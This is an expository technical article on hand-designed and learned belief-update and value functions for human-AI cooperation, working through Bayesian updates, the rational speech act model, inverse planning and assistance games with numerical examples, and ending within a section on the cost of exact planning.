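# Hand-designed and learned belief-update and value functions in human-AI cooperation

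## What belief-update and value functions do in a cooperative task

A machine that works with a person usually lacks information the person has, such as which part to fetch or how much a delay would matter, and has to infer it from words and actions during the task. To do this, it relies mainly on two functions. A belief-update function takes the machine's current belief and a new message or action, and returns a new belief. A value function gives the total future reward the machine can expect from a situation, or from a particular action in it. Either function is hand-designed if engineers write it in advance for a given task, and learned if they fit it to data or to experience of interaction, usually as the weights of a neural network. Learning sometimes produces unplanned habits of communication, which can work very well within the pair that developed them but badly with other partners.

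### A game with three objects

In a referential game, one player's message must lead the other to a target among several candidates. *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2020) introduces the game with a blue sphere, a red sphere and a blue cone. The speaker (called the teacher in the paper) knows which object is the target and may send one word, either a colour or a shape, to help the listener (the student) pick it out. Both players see all the candidates and receive the same reward, which is 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 if not, minus a small penalty c for each word.

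The listener's belief assigns a probability to each object. The starting belief, called the prior, is 1/3 for each because the listener has no reason to favour any of them. After hearing a word, the listener updates the belief using Bayes' rule, multiplying each object's probability by the likelihood (the chance of hearing that word if that object were the target) and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. A literal listener considers only whether the word is true of each object, so the likelihood is 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. "Blue" changes the probabilities from 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 to 1/3, 0, 1/3, which rescale to 1/2, 0, 1/2.

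| Word | Blue sphere | Red sphere | Blue cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "blue" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "red" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "sphere" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "cone" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ones and zeros look crude, but here they do no harm. Each object has exactly two true words, so a speaker who tossed a coin between them would say "blue" half the time for either blue object, and the halves cancel in the rescaling. What the table does show is that no word singles out the blue sphere for a literal listener. (A pragmatic listener, who also asks why the speaker chose this word over the others, can do better.)

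### From a belief to an action

To turn beliefs into actions, the listener needs a policy, and a good policy has to compare actions whose benefits arrive later. In the full version of the game that Yuan and colleagues define, the listener may wait for another word instead of guessing. After "blue", guessing either blue object succeeds half the time, so guessing is worth 1/2. Waiting carries a penalty of c, but the next word ("sphere" or "cone") identifies the object, so waiting is worth 1 − c. If c is 0.1, waiting is worth 0.9 and is the better choice. A listener that considered only immediate reward would guess instead, because waiting brings nothing but the penalty at that step.

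A function that rates single actions in this way is called a Q-function. The value of a situation is the Q-value of the best action available in it, provided the agent acts well afterwards.

The general version of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of an agent that acts without ever seeing the true state of the world. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, set out its two central formulas. After action a and observation o, the new belief b′ in each state s′ is

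b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here T gives the chance that the action moves the world from s to s′, O gives the chance of the observation in the new state, and the sign ∝ stands for the rescaling. The value of a belief is then

U(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) · U(b′) ]

R is the reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The second formula contains the first, because b′ is the output of the belief update. A mistake in the update therefore affects every value the agent computes.

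An agent with a correct value function can still choose badly if its belief update is wrong, as an old example in this field shows. One of two doors hides a prize and the other hides a tiger. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger door gives −100, and listening for a growl gives −1. The agent mishears which side the growl comes from 15% of the time. With one decision left, an agent that gives probability p to the tiger being on the left expects 10p − 100(1 − p) from opening the right-hand door, which beats listening only when p is above 0.9. If p starts at 0.5, hearing one growl from the left raises it to 0.85. Opening the door would then be worth −6.5, so the agent should keep listening. A second growl from the same side raises p to about 0.97 and the value of opening to about 6.7. If the designer had wrongly assumed that the agent mishears only 5% of the time, the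 agent would reach 0.95 after the first growl, value opening the door at 4.5, and open it, losing 6.5 on average.

### Beliefs about a partner

Unlike the tiger, a partner reasons about the agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi consider what happens when a second agent also listens and opens doors. The first agent could treat the second as noise, as if each door had a one in ten chance of opening by itself each turn. Growls then become less informative, because a door may have opened between one growl and the next, and the first agent can never learn how the second behaves. Their alternative, the interactive POMDP, adds a partner model to the hidden state. This model describes how the partner chooses actions or messages, and may include the partner's beliefs and preferences. Reasoning about another agent's beliefs, goals and intentions is called theory of mind.

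In the three-object game, the speaker's value function must include an estimate of the listener's belief-update function. The speaker knows the target and the objects on the table, and is uncertain only about the listener. To rate the word "blue", the speaker must predict that a literal listener who hears it will assign the three objects probabilities of 1/2, 0 and 1/2. If the target is the blue sphere, the word's value is therefore 1/2 minus its cost. In each round, the speaker values the possible words and sends one, then the listener updates its beliefs and values the possible actions. If the game continues, the speaker revises its estimate of the listener.

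Tracking beliefs about beliefs quickly becomes computationally demanding. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) explains that in an interactive POMDP, one agent's update invokes the other's, which invokes the first agent's again, down to whatever depth the designer allows. Strictly, the speaker should hold a probability distribution over all the distributions that the listener might hold. Yuan and colleagues replace this with a single best estimate, which is reasonable in their game because the listener starts from a known, even belief and follows a deterministic rule. Exact solutions are rarely available even without a partner to model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, describes computing the exact belief and the best policy for it as "wildly intractable".

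That difficulty is one reason to learn the functions. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy or value function using the rewards its actions bring. It often gets this experience through self-play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. In cooperative settings, the term also covers two different agents that train together and are then tested together.

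### The communicative learning formalism

The terms "belief-update function" and "value function" appear as a pair in Yuan's dissertation *Communicative Learning* (2022) and in Yuan and Zhu's article of the same title (2023). Both works treat learning as an exchange between a teacher, who knows some model, such as a concept or a reward, and a student, who has to learn it. The teacher and the student can each be a person or a machine.

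The teacher cannot see how far the student has got, and so keeps a belief about the student's "learning state". Two functions maintain this belief. ψ predicts how a message will change the student's state, and φ predicts what a student in a given state will reply. The student keeps two beliefs, one about the model and one about the teacher's impression of the student. The student updates the first using π, the probability that the teacher would send this message if a given model were the true one. For the second, ζ and ξ track how the teacher's impression shifts after sending a message and after receiving one. The formalism stops at this level to keep the nesting of beliefs finite. A value function Q rates the teacher's possible messages, and another, V, rates the student's replies.

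In each round, the teacher picks a message by its Q-value, the student updates both beliefs and picks a reply by its V-value, and then both revise their estimates of each other. Both choices follow Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that an agent's probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with the option's value. The probability of a message is proportional to exp(βQ), where β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. Given two options worth 1 and 1/2, an agent with β = 0 picks at random, while one with β = 4 picks the better option about 7.4 times as often as the other.

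The terms "belief-update function" and "value function" are both used loosely here. Yuan calls the five ingredients ψ, φ, π, ζ and ξ "belief-update functions", though they are parts of a partner model. In the earlier paper on referential games, the belief-update function is the complete rule, which takes the candidates, the current belief and the message and returns a new belief. The complete rule is the better unit for comparing systems, since a learned network may perform the whole update without any separate part that corresponds to π. "Value function" also has a broad meaning. In one of Yuan and Zhu's examples, Q measures how far a single training example moves the student towards the right parameters. This is a greedy score for the next step, not a forecast of total reward, so a system can fit the formalism without planning ahead.

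Yuan and Zhu briefly describe two usual ways to obtain these functions. One is to use "predefined heuristic functions", which somebody engineers for a particular task. Most of the algorithms they survey use such functions, as does their own human-robot game. The other is to learn the functions as a norm of communication that emerges while the same teacher and student work through many tasks together. They add that, with either approach, the teacher's functions and the student's have to fit each other. In all the work they survey, each teacher suits only one student, or one type of student.

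### Conventions

A norm that emerges in this way is a convention. In David Lewis's standard analysis from 1969, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) presents it, a convention is an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, a situation in which people can coordinate for mutual benefit in more than one way. Lewis requires that everyone in the group conform to a regularity and expect the others to conform. They must roughly agree in their preferences over the outcomes, and each must want everyone to conform so long as nearly everyone does. There must also be an incompatible regularity that they would have wanted to follow on the same terms. Driving on the right qualifies because driving on the left would have worked as well.

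Lewis also requires all of this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two neural networks would struggle to meet this requirement, but it is among the most disputed parts of the definition. Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as the speakers of an isolated language might. Without the common knowledge requirement, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem and could have been otherwise, and learned agents can certainly have that.

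The three objects leave room for such regularities, even if every word has to be true. Suppose one pair of players uses "blue" for the blue sphere, "sphere" for the red sphere and "cone" for the cone. Another pair uses "sphere" for the blue sphere, "red" for the red sphere and "blue" for the cone. Each pair succeeds every time. But if the first pair's speaker plays with the second pair's listener, the listener picks the cone on hearing "blue" and the blue sphere on hearing "sphere". Only "cone" still works, and only if the listener falls back on its ordinary meaning. The new pair then averages one success in three, the same as blind guessing. A literal listener with no convention would average two in three with the same speaker. Testing agents together after separate training is called cross-play, and a high score in self-play is weak evidence of a high score in cross-play.

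### What designers fix and what they fit

Yuan and Zhu's division into hand-designed and learned approaches is too coarse for most real systems, as Yuan's dissertation shows. It compares the teachers in thirteen earlier methods. Twelve have a value function that somebody wrote out as a formula. The thirteenth, learning to teach, learns its value function through reinforcement learning, so Yuan classifies it as learned, but it tracks the student with fixed formulas.

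Each part of a belief update can be hand-designed or learned, so it is more accurate to classify the parts separately. For the listener who hears "blue", someone chose the three hypotheses, one per object. Bayes' rule only multiplies, so a possibility left out at the start can never come back. Someone also chose the prior of 1/3 for each object. If records showed that people ask for the cone half the time and for each sphere a quarter of the time, a listener with a prior fitted to those records would hear "blue" and assign 1/3 to the blue sphere and 2/3 to the cone. The partner model assumed that speakers never misname a colour. If it were instead fitted to speakers who get one colour in ten wrong, the red sphere would keep about a 5% chance under the equal prior.

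The reward can be treated the same way. If a wrong pick loses a point instead of earning nothing, then guessing after "blue" is worth 0, and waiting is better whenever its penalty is below 1, rather than below 1/2 as before. In many tasks the person knows the reward and the machine does not, which is the starting point of assistance games. The planner, which turns beliefs and rewards into a choice, can enumerate the possible futures or use a trained network to estimate their value. Any of these parts can be fixed while the others are fitted.

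How good a given mixture of hand-designed and learned functions is depends first on the labour, data and computation it needs. A literal update for three objects takes a few minutes to write and needs no data, but someone has to write a new one for every task, and the work grows when people use words loosely. Learned functions replace that labour with data and training time. The timing of the computation also differs. Yuan and colleagues object that interactive POMDPs must plan afresh for every new set of objects, whereas their own agents train once as a pair and then play any game of that kind.

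The other criteria concern the human partner. Readability is whether people can follow what a message means and why the machine believes what it does. Anyone can check the table of literal updates in a way that nobody can check a network's weights. Adaptation is how quickly the machine adjusts to the particular person it is working with. Zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with a new partner without any joint practice, may be the hardest criterion to meet, because a new person who says "blue" hasn't agreed to either pair's code.

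## Hand-designed belief updates

A literal listener who hears "blue" in the three-object game gives the blue sphere and the blue cone equal chances. Most people would lean towards the sphere, because a speaker who meant the cone could have said "cone" and left no doubt. A designer can build this reasoning into a machine by changing only the likelihood in the belief update. The usual hand-written likelihood comes from the rational speech act model for words and from inverse planning for actions. Inverse planning infers a person's goal from what they do.

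### Words: the rational speech act model

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, introduced the model for games much like this one, and Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, set out its general form. It starts from the literal listener, whose belief in object w after word u is L₀(w | u). Next comes a speaker who wants that literal listener to end up believing in the right object, and who chooses words with Boltzmann rationality:

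S(u | w) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(w | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the cost of the word, and α does the job that β did earlier. Last comes the pragmatic listener, who applies Bayes' rule to this imagined speaker:

L(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) · P(w)

If words carry no penalty and α is 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel. The speaker then chooses each word in proportion to how strongly the literal listener would believe in the target after hearing it. For the blue sphere, that belief would be 1/2 after either "blue" or "sphere", so the speaker says each half the time. For the blue cone, it would be 1/2 after "blue" and 1 after "cone", so the speaker says "blue" a third of the time.

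| Target | "blue" | "red" | "sphere" | "cone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sphere | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Red sphere | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Blue cone | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

To interpret "blue", the pragmatic listener takes the values in that word's column and rescales them so they sum to 1. With equal priors, 1/2 for the sphere and 1/3 for the cone become 0.6 and 0.4.

If the designer sets α to 4, the speaker's weight for calling the cone "blue" falls to (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, against 1 for "cone", so the speaker says "blue" for the cone one time in seventeen. After hearing "blue", the listener then gives the blue sphere a probability of about 0.89 and the cone 0.11. Changing this one number in the designer's code can change what the machine does, even though the objects, the words and the person stay the same. If waiting for a second word carries a penalty of 0.2, waiting is worth 0.8, so a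 listener with α = 1 should wait and a listener with α = 4 should guess. The choice of object can also change. With the earlier prior of 1/2 for the cone and 1/4 for each sphere, and the speaker choosing words as above, the listener with α = 1 gives the blue sphere 0.43 and picks the cone, while the listener with α = 4 gives the blue sphere 0.81 and picks it.

Costs and alternatives matter about as much. If "cone" has a cost of log 2 (about 0.69), it is worth no more to the speaker than "blue", and the listener returns to even odds for any α. If the speaker can also use two-word phrases such as "blue sphere" at no extra cost, the listener's belief in the sphere after hearing only "blue" drops from 0.89 to about 0.65, even with α = 4, because a speaker who wanted to be clear could have used a two-word phrase. So the designer has to decide what the speaker could have said instead. Goodman and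 Frank list where these alternatives come from among the open questions.

The model predicts people's average behaviour well. Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online and divided them into three groups. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and another on which object a speaker meant by a given word. The third bet on the object without understanding the word, so that the prior was measured rather than assumed. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. The listener correlation falls to 0.87 without the easy cases, in which the model predicts 0 or 100. These correlations are with group averages, so they don't show how well the model fits any particular person a machine might work with.

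Mathematically, the reasoning can continue beyond one round. If a speaker anticipates the pragmatic listener, and a further listener anticipates that speaker, the belief in the sphere rises from 0.6 to about 0.64 (with α = 1). Goodman and Frank call the evidence for deeper reasoning mixed. In several experiments, people performed at chance when a game required more rounds of reasoning, though in a later experiment about 15% of participants showed signs of reasoning this deeply.

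A machine can also be the speaker, and the person then has to interpret its messages pragmatically. In earlier work, people who thought an ambiguous message came from ChatGPT interpreted it less pragmatically than people who thought it came from an adult. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested pragmatic interpretation of a machine's messages under time pressure. Their 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers from four drones and clicked on those that became critical, with help from a voice assistant. For half the participants, the assistant named every problem in full, in order, until it ran out of speaking time. For the rest, a planner built on the rational speech act model shortened "drone 3, battery low" to "battery low" when it calculated that the participant could infer which drone it meant, and used the time saved to report other problems.

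Participants with the planner caught 85.8% of problems, against 78.5% with the full announcements. They resolved 95.3% of the shortened alerts, compared with 97.9% of complete ones, and their first click after a shortened alert was right 92.7% of the time, compared with an expected 29% from the words alone. So people do make the inference when the speaker is a machine. How much the short wording itself helped is harder to say because, as Das and colleagues point out, the planner also chose different problems to mention and different moments to mention them. The experimenters also controlled what each participant knew by briefing them before every scene, whereas an assistant in ordinary use would have to estimate what its user knows.

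### Actions: inverse planning

Inverse planning replaces the speaker with a planner. The designer lists the goals a person might have and computes, for each goal g, how good every available action would be for someone pursuing it. That gives a Q-function per goal. Boltzmann rationality turns the Q-values into likelihoods, and Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of the observed actions into the prior:

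P(g | a₁ … a_T) ∝ P(g) · Πₜ [ exp(β · Q_g(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σₐ exp(β · Q_g(sₜ, a)) ]

Suppose a person wants either a cup or a plate. The cup is two steps ahead and two to the left, and the plate is two steps ahead and two to the right. The person can step forward, left or right, and each step has a cost of 1. If they want the cup, stepping forward or left first leads to a total cost of 4, and stepping right first leads to a total cost of 6. With β = 0.5, the probabilities of stepping forward, left and right are about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. If they want the plate, the probabilities for left and right are swapped.

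If the person steps forward, the likelihood is 0.42 under both goals and the belief stays at 1/2. If the person steps left, the likelihoods are 0.42 and 0.16, and the belief that the goal is the cup rises to 0.73. A second step left raises it to 0.88. With β = 2, a single step left would have raised it to 0.98. Here too, a parameter determines how fast the belief changes, and a machine with a high β will be almost certain of the goal after one step left, even if the person was only avoiding a chair.

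Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, tested an agent that infers its partner's intentions. They used a game based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players share a kitchen. Two players had to chop and cook vegetables and serve soup without communicating. Of the 111 participants, some played with the inferring agent, some with a planning agent that ignored its partner's intentions, and the rest with each other. The inferring agent started with equal probabilities for all subtasks and updated them using the partner's last move. To estimate the likelihoods, it simulated each subtask a hundred times and counted how often that move came up, adding one to every count so that a single odd move could never rule out a subtask. If both players seemed to be pursuing the same subtask and the partner was closer, the agent left it to the partner.

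People scored about 122 points more per kitchen with the inferring agent than with the agent that ignored intentions (95% interval 70 to 174). A dish served at once earns 150 points. Pairs of people scored higher still. The benefit was largest in kitchens with long walks between stations, where duplicated work wastes the most time. This is good evidence that the complete agent, which needed no training, helps people, but weaker evidence for the inference alone, because the agent that ignored intentions also lacked the rule about giving way. Lim and colleagues note that this rule amounts to a simple heuristic of assuming that a closer partner has the task covered, and an agent that gave way by distance alone might have earned some of the same points.

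In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) isolated the effects of the components more carefully. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, keeps a belief over which agents are working on which subtasks. With two agents and two subtasks there are four possible allocations, including the two in which both agents work on the same subtask. The prior gives more weight to allocations that the agents can finish quickly. Each agent uses the Boltzmann likelihood to compute how well everyone's moves fit each allocation, then plans its own part in the most probable one. They compared these agents with agents that lacked one component or another, in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table gives the average number of steps to finish for teams whose agents were all of the same kind.

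| Agent | Team of two | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same prior, never updates | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Equal prior, updates | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Greedy, ignores others | 71.1 | 75.9 |

In a team of two, removing the belief update adds about two steps, while removing the designed prior adds fifteen. Much of the apparent skill at reading a partner comes from the designer's advance knowledge of which allocations make sense. Updating matters more with three agents and in recipes that can be completed in several orders, where agents with fixed beliefs could get stuck, each holding an ingredient and waiting for the other to put one down. When Wang and colleagues paired different kinds of agent without any practice, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps and the version with an equal prior averaged 48.8, a difference within the margin of error.

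Forty-five people watched six scenes and judged what each agent was doing, but no people played in the kitchens themselves. Their judgements matched the beliefs of Bayesian Delegation better than those of any of the reduced versions. These beliefs are probabilities attached to named subtasks, so anyone who wants to know why an agent took the lettuce, for example, can look up its beliefs at that step.

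### Words and actions together

People often speak and act at the same time, and their words and actions can clarify each other. Someone who puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives" wants three of each. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system for handling such requests. CLIPS models the person as having a goal, making a joint plan, following it with Boltzmann rationality, and sometimes saying a few of its important steps aloud. For each possible goal, it multiplies the likelihood of the person's actions by the likelihood of their words, which it computes with the help of a language model. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that are still plausible.

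Although the joint plan covers both the assistant's actions and the person's, CLIPS updates its beliefs about the person's goal using only the person's actions, and treats its own as interventions. If it counted its own actions as evidence too, an assistant that had been standing still would infer that the person must have a goal that needs no help.

In 30 puzzles with locked doors, coloured keys and four gems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both words and actions, 0.55 with words alone and 0.31 with actions alone. GPT-4V scored lowest, at 0.29, but it dates from 2023 and its score is no guide to how current models would do. The 100 people who judged the same puzzles averaged 0.67, and their goal inferences correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93. An assistant that took each instruction literally and carried it out in the quickest way needed plans about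 1.55 times as long. The 100 people only gave judgements, however, and CLIPS assisted a simulated person who followed a joint plan of the kind it assumes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore showed that the update works when its assumptions hold, but did not test how well it works with people who plan differently.

### The calculation these models share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that many of these designs are versions of one calculation. They treat communication as a transport problem, in which the speaker moves the listener's beliefs from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. Both parties start from a shared table of which messages fit which hypotheses. Rescaling the rows so that each message's entries add up to its prior gives a listener. Rescaling the columns so that each hypothesis's entries add up to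 its prior gives a speaker who takes account of that listener. Repeating the two steps, which is called Sinkhorn scaling, leads to the best plan for both.

In the three-object game, with equal priors over objects and over words, the belief in the sphere after "blue" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.64, and converges to 2/3. The rational speech act model uses only one or two rounds, as do several models of teaching and some assistance-game methods, whereas models of pedagogical reasoning continue until the beliefs converge. Inverse planning has the same form, with actions in place of words. It needs only one round when the person is simply doing the task and has not chosen those actions to inform an observer.

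In this version of the theory, the rationality parameter λ acts once, as a power applied to every entry in the starting table. For the three objects, it only multiplies whole rows by a constant, which the scaling undoes, so the fully scaled answer is 2/3 for any λ. If a model stops scaling early, its answer can depend on λ. The one-round model needed λ = 3.4 to match people's guesses about how many of three apples were red, while the fully scaled model matched them with any value. When messages fit hypotheses to different degrees, λ affects the fully scaled answer too, and a large λ magnifies any disagreement between the two parties' tables.

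Wang and colleagues prove that small differences between the parties' tables or priors lead to only small differences between their plans. In simulations where they altered 3% of one party's table, full scaling was also more robust than a single round. This is reassuring for a designer who gets a few entries slightly wrong, but it helps less with a partner who isn't doing the calculation at all, such as one with a private code from earlier games or a hurried person who says the first true word that comes to mind.

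### What the designer has to supply

All these systems can interpret the first word or move they observe because somebody has already written down the hypotheses. A learned system needs earlier data to do this. Lim and colleagues drew a graph of the subtasks for making soup, Bayesian Delegation needs the recipe, and CLIPS needs the list of gems and a formal description of the doors and keys. Lecture notes from Stanford CS224u, a course on natural language understanding, list a "hand-specified lexicon" among the limitations of the rational speech act model and describe the model as having "few chances to learn from data".

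The lists grow quickly with more agents and subtasks. Two agents and two subtasks have four possible allocations, but four agents and six subtasks have 6⁴, or 1,296. CLIPS goes through every goal and plan, which its designers say will stop working in larger settings. They suggest sampling the most likely hypotheses instead. Goodman and Frank warn of a similar problem with the number of possible utterances.

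Nested beliefs would multiply these numbers again, so each design has a hand-set limit on the nesting. The rational speech act model ends at a literal listener, and the agents in Lim and colleagues' kitchens reason about their partners but not about what their partners think of them. In Bayesian Delegation, an agent working on a separate subtask assumes that its partners expect everyone else to stand still, and it plans around them accordingly. CLIPS avoids the regress by assuming that the person has planned for both parties. These assumptions seem sensible for people who are cooperating and not trying to outguess each other, but a wrong assumption about the partner distorts every later update.

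Recent work has relaxed the fixed lists more than the assumptions about how people behave. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) class Bayesian Delegation among the methods limited to a finite set of goals, and object that the same ingredients can become countless dishes. In their system, a language model proposes goals during the task and drops those that no longer fit, and the robot asks a question when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting. In cooking tasks, the system made fewer mistakes than versions that used only words or only actions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) studies robots that choose actions to draw out a person's goal, but it still relies on hand-specified sets of policies. It also assumes that people always act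 rationally, make no mistakes and never change the task partway through.

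## Hand-designed value functions in assistance games

A robot that has worked out what a person probably wants must still choose what to do next. If it gives soup a 60% chance and salad 40%, it can start on the soup or do something useful for both. The person can see which dish the robot favors and choose a next step that makes clear which one they want. An assistance game combines the robot's and the person's choices in one calculation, using a value function that engineers specify and solve for each task.

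### The game and its reduction

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the game. The right-hand column of the table gives an example from a kitchen.

| Part | Meaning | In a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | Which ingredients are chopped, puréed or toasted |
| A_H, A_R | Actions of the person and of the robot | Chop, slice or wait; only the robot can purée and toast |
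| T | How actions change the state | Chopping turns a whole tomato into a chopped one |
| Θ | Possible reward parameters | Soup, salad |
| R | The reward both players share | 1 if the dish the person wanted is ready |
| P₀ | Starting probabilities, which both players know | Raw ingredients, each dish equally likely |
| γ | Discount on later rewards | 0.9, say |

At the start of an assistance game, only the person learns the true parameter θ. Both the person and the robot see the state and each other's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older method, infers a reward function from behaviour, usually assuming that the person does the task as well as possible without considering anyone else. If a robot adopted the inferred reward as its own, it would start seeking coffee for itself after watching someone make coffee. In an assistance game, the robot's reward is always the same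 as the person's.

Two players with different information normally face the nested beliefs described earlier, and the known general methods take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this because the person's only private information is θ, which they learn at the start. They use an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Each turn, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "chop spinach if you want salad, and wait if you want soup". The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and the best policy for this POMDP gives the best pair of policies for the game. The two players can therefore play optimally using only the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

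The reduction assumes that the players have agreed on all the rules beforehand, which its inventors call "clearly infeasible in reality".

### Why acting optimally alone is poor teaching

In one example, a person first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then works alone and can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

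Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who thinks only of their own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. If the robot assumes that the person acts this way, it concludes that θ is below 0.5, plans for the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot's output is worth 4.1 more. By the same calculation, one of each is the better choice for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), whereas a person acting alone would choose it only at exactly 0.5.

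This matters for the belief update too, because a robot that assumes its user behaves like an expert gives the user a reason not to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that watches someone steer it around a grid and must then collect rewards by itself, starting from a random square. They drew 500 reward functions, and the robot did better after routes that an algorithm had chosen to be informative than after routes that earned the most. The highest-earning route goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map.

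### A value function over states and beliefs

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, wrote out the value function for a person who teaches in this way but chooses somewhat noisily. They assume that the person knows what the robot believes, and can see which action the robot is starting before choosing their own. If the person's true parameter is θ, then

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ · E[ Q(s′, b′, a′_H, a′_R; θ) ]

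Like the general POMDP formula, this one adds the reward for this step to the discounted value of everything afterwards. That later value depends on the new state s′, the robot's new belief b′ after seeing a_H, the action a′_R the robot will choose given b′, and the person's next action a′_H. The expectation E averages over s′ and a′_H, which are uncertain. The formula must include the belief because the robot acts on it. If a person wants soup, a counter of chopped tomatoes is worth more to them when the robot believes they want soup than when it believes they want salad.

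Two more formulas complete the system. The person chooses with Boltzmann rationality, and the robot uses that choice rule as its likelihood:

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ)

The robot then takes the action with the highest Q, averaged over its belief and over the person's likely replies.

In this game, the belief update and the value depend on each other, whereas in the tiger problem only the value depended on the update. The robot's interpretation of an action depends on how the person chooses actions, the person chooses by Q, and Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action. A solution is a fixed point, consisting of a way for the person to choose actions and a way for the robot to interpret them, each correct given the other. The person is then pedagogic, and the robot is pragmatic in the same sense as the pragmatic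 listener.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a building task to show how much this can change. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a third block, and then the robot adds the fourth. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot starts with a 0.2 probability that the person wants the wide shape.

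A literal robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape must put a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall one could start with either block. After a block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises from 0.2 to only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 1/3, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. A person who wants the wide shape cannot prevent this. Assuming a more rational person does not help, because 1/3 is already the figure for a perfectly rational one.

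A pedagogic person thinks about the robot's reply. If they want the tall shape, a block on top removes all doubt, while a block at the side leaves some chance that the robot will add another at the side. Starting on top is slightly better, so a perfectly rational teacher always does it. A pragmatic robot can therefore take a block at the side as certain evidence for the wide shape. (If a person who wants the tall shape starts at the side without thinking about it, that certainty is misplaced.)

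The fixed point may not be unique. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. Pressing the blue button for the red object and the red button for the blue one works just as well, provided the robot interprets the buttons that way. So even a completely hand-designed system can need a convention that its equations don't determine. People tend to settle on whichever solution stands out, and Fisac and colleagues expect robots will need to account for this.

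The solution was tested in a simulated kitchen with four recipes, where the person could not name the dish. The table gives the chance that the pair cooked the right dish. In the IRL pair, the person ignored what the robot might infer from their actions, and the robot interpreted those actions literally.

| Simulated person | IRL pair | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
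| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when the teacher acts almost at random. The comparison also changes both players at once, so it cannot separate the benefit of the person's teaching from the benefit of the robot's interpretation.

### The cost of exact planning

The coordinator's POMDP has few states but many actions, because each action includes a complete rule that gives the person's action for each value of θ. There are |A_H|^|Θ| such rules, and each can be combined with any of the |A_R| robot actions. With two ingredients, each player has three actions (prepare either one, or wait), so the coordinator has 3² × 3 = 27 actions with two recipes, 81 with three and 2,187 with six. Exact solvers compare plans, and a two-step plan fixes one action now and another for each of the three things the person might do next. There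 are 27⁴ such plans with 27 actions, about half a million, and about 43 million with 81 actions.

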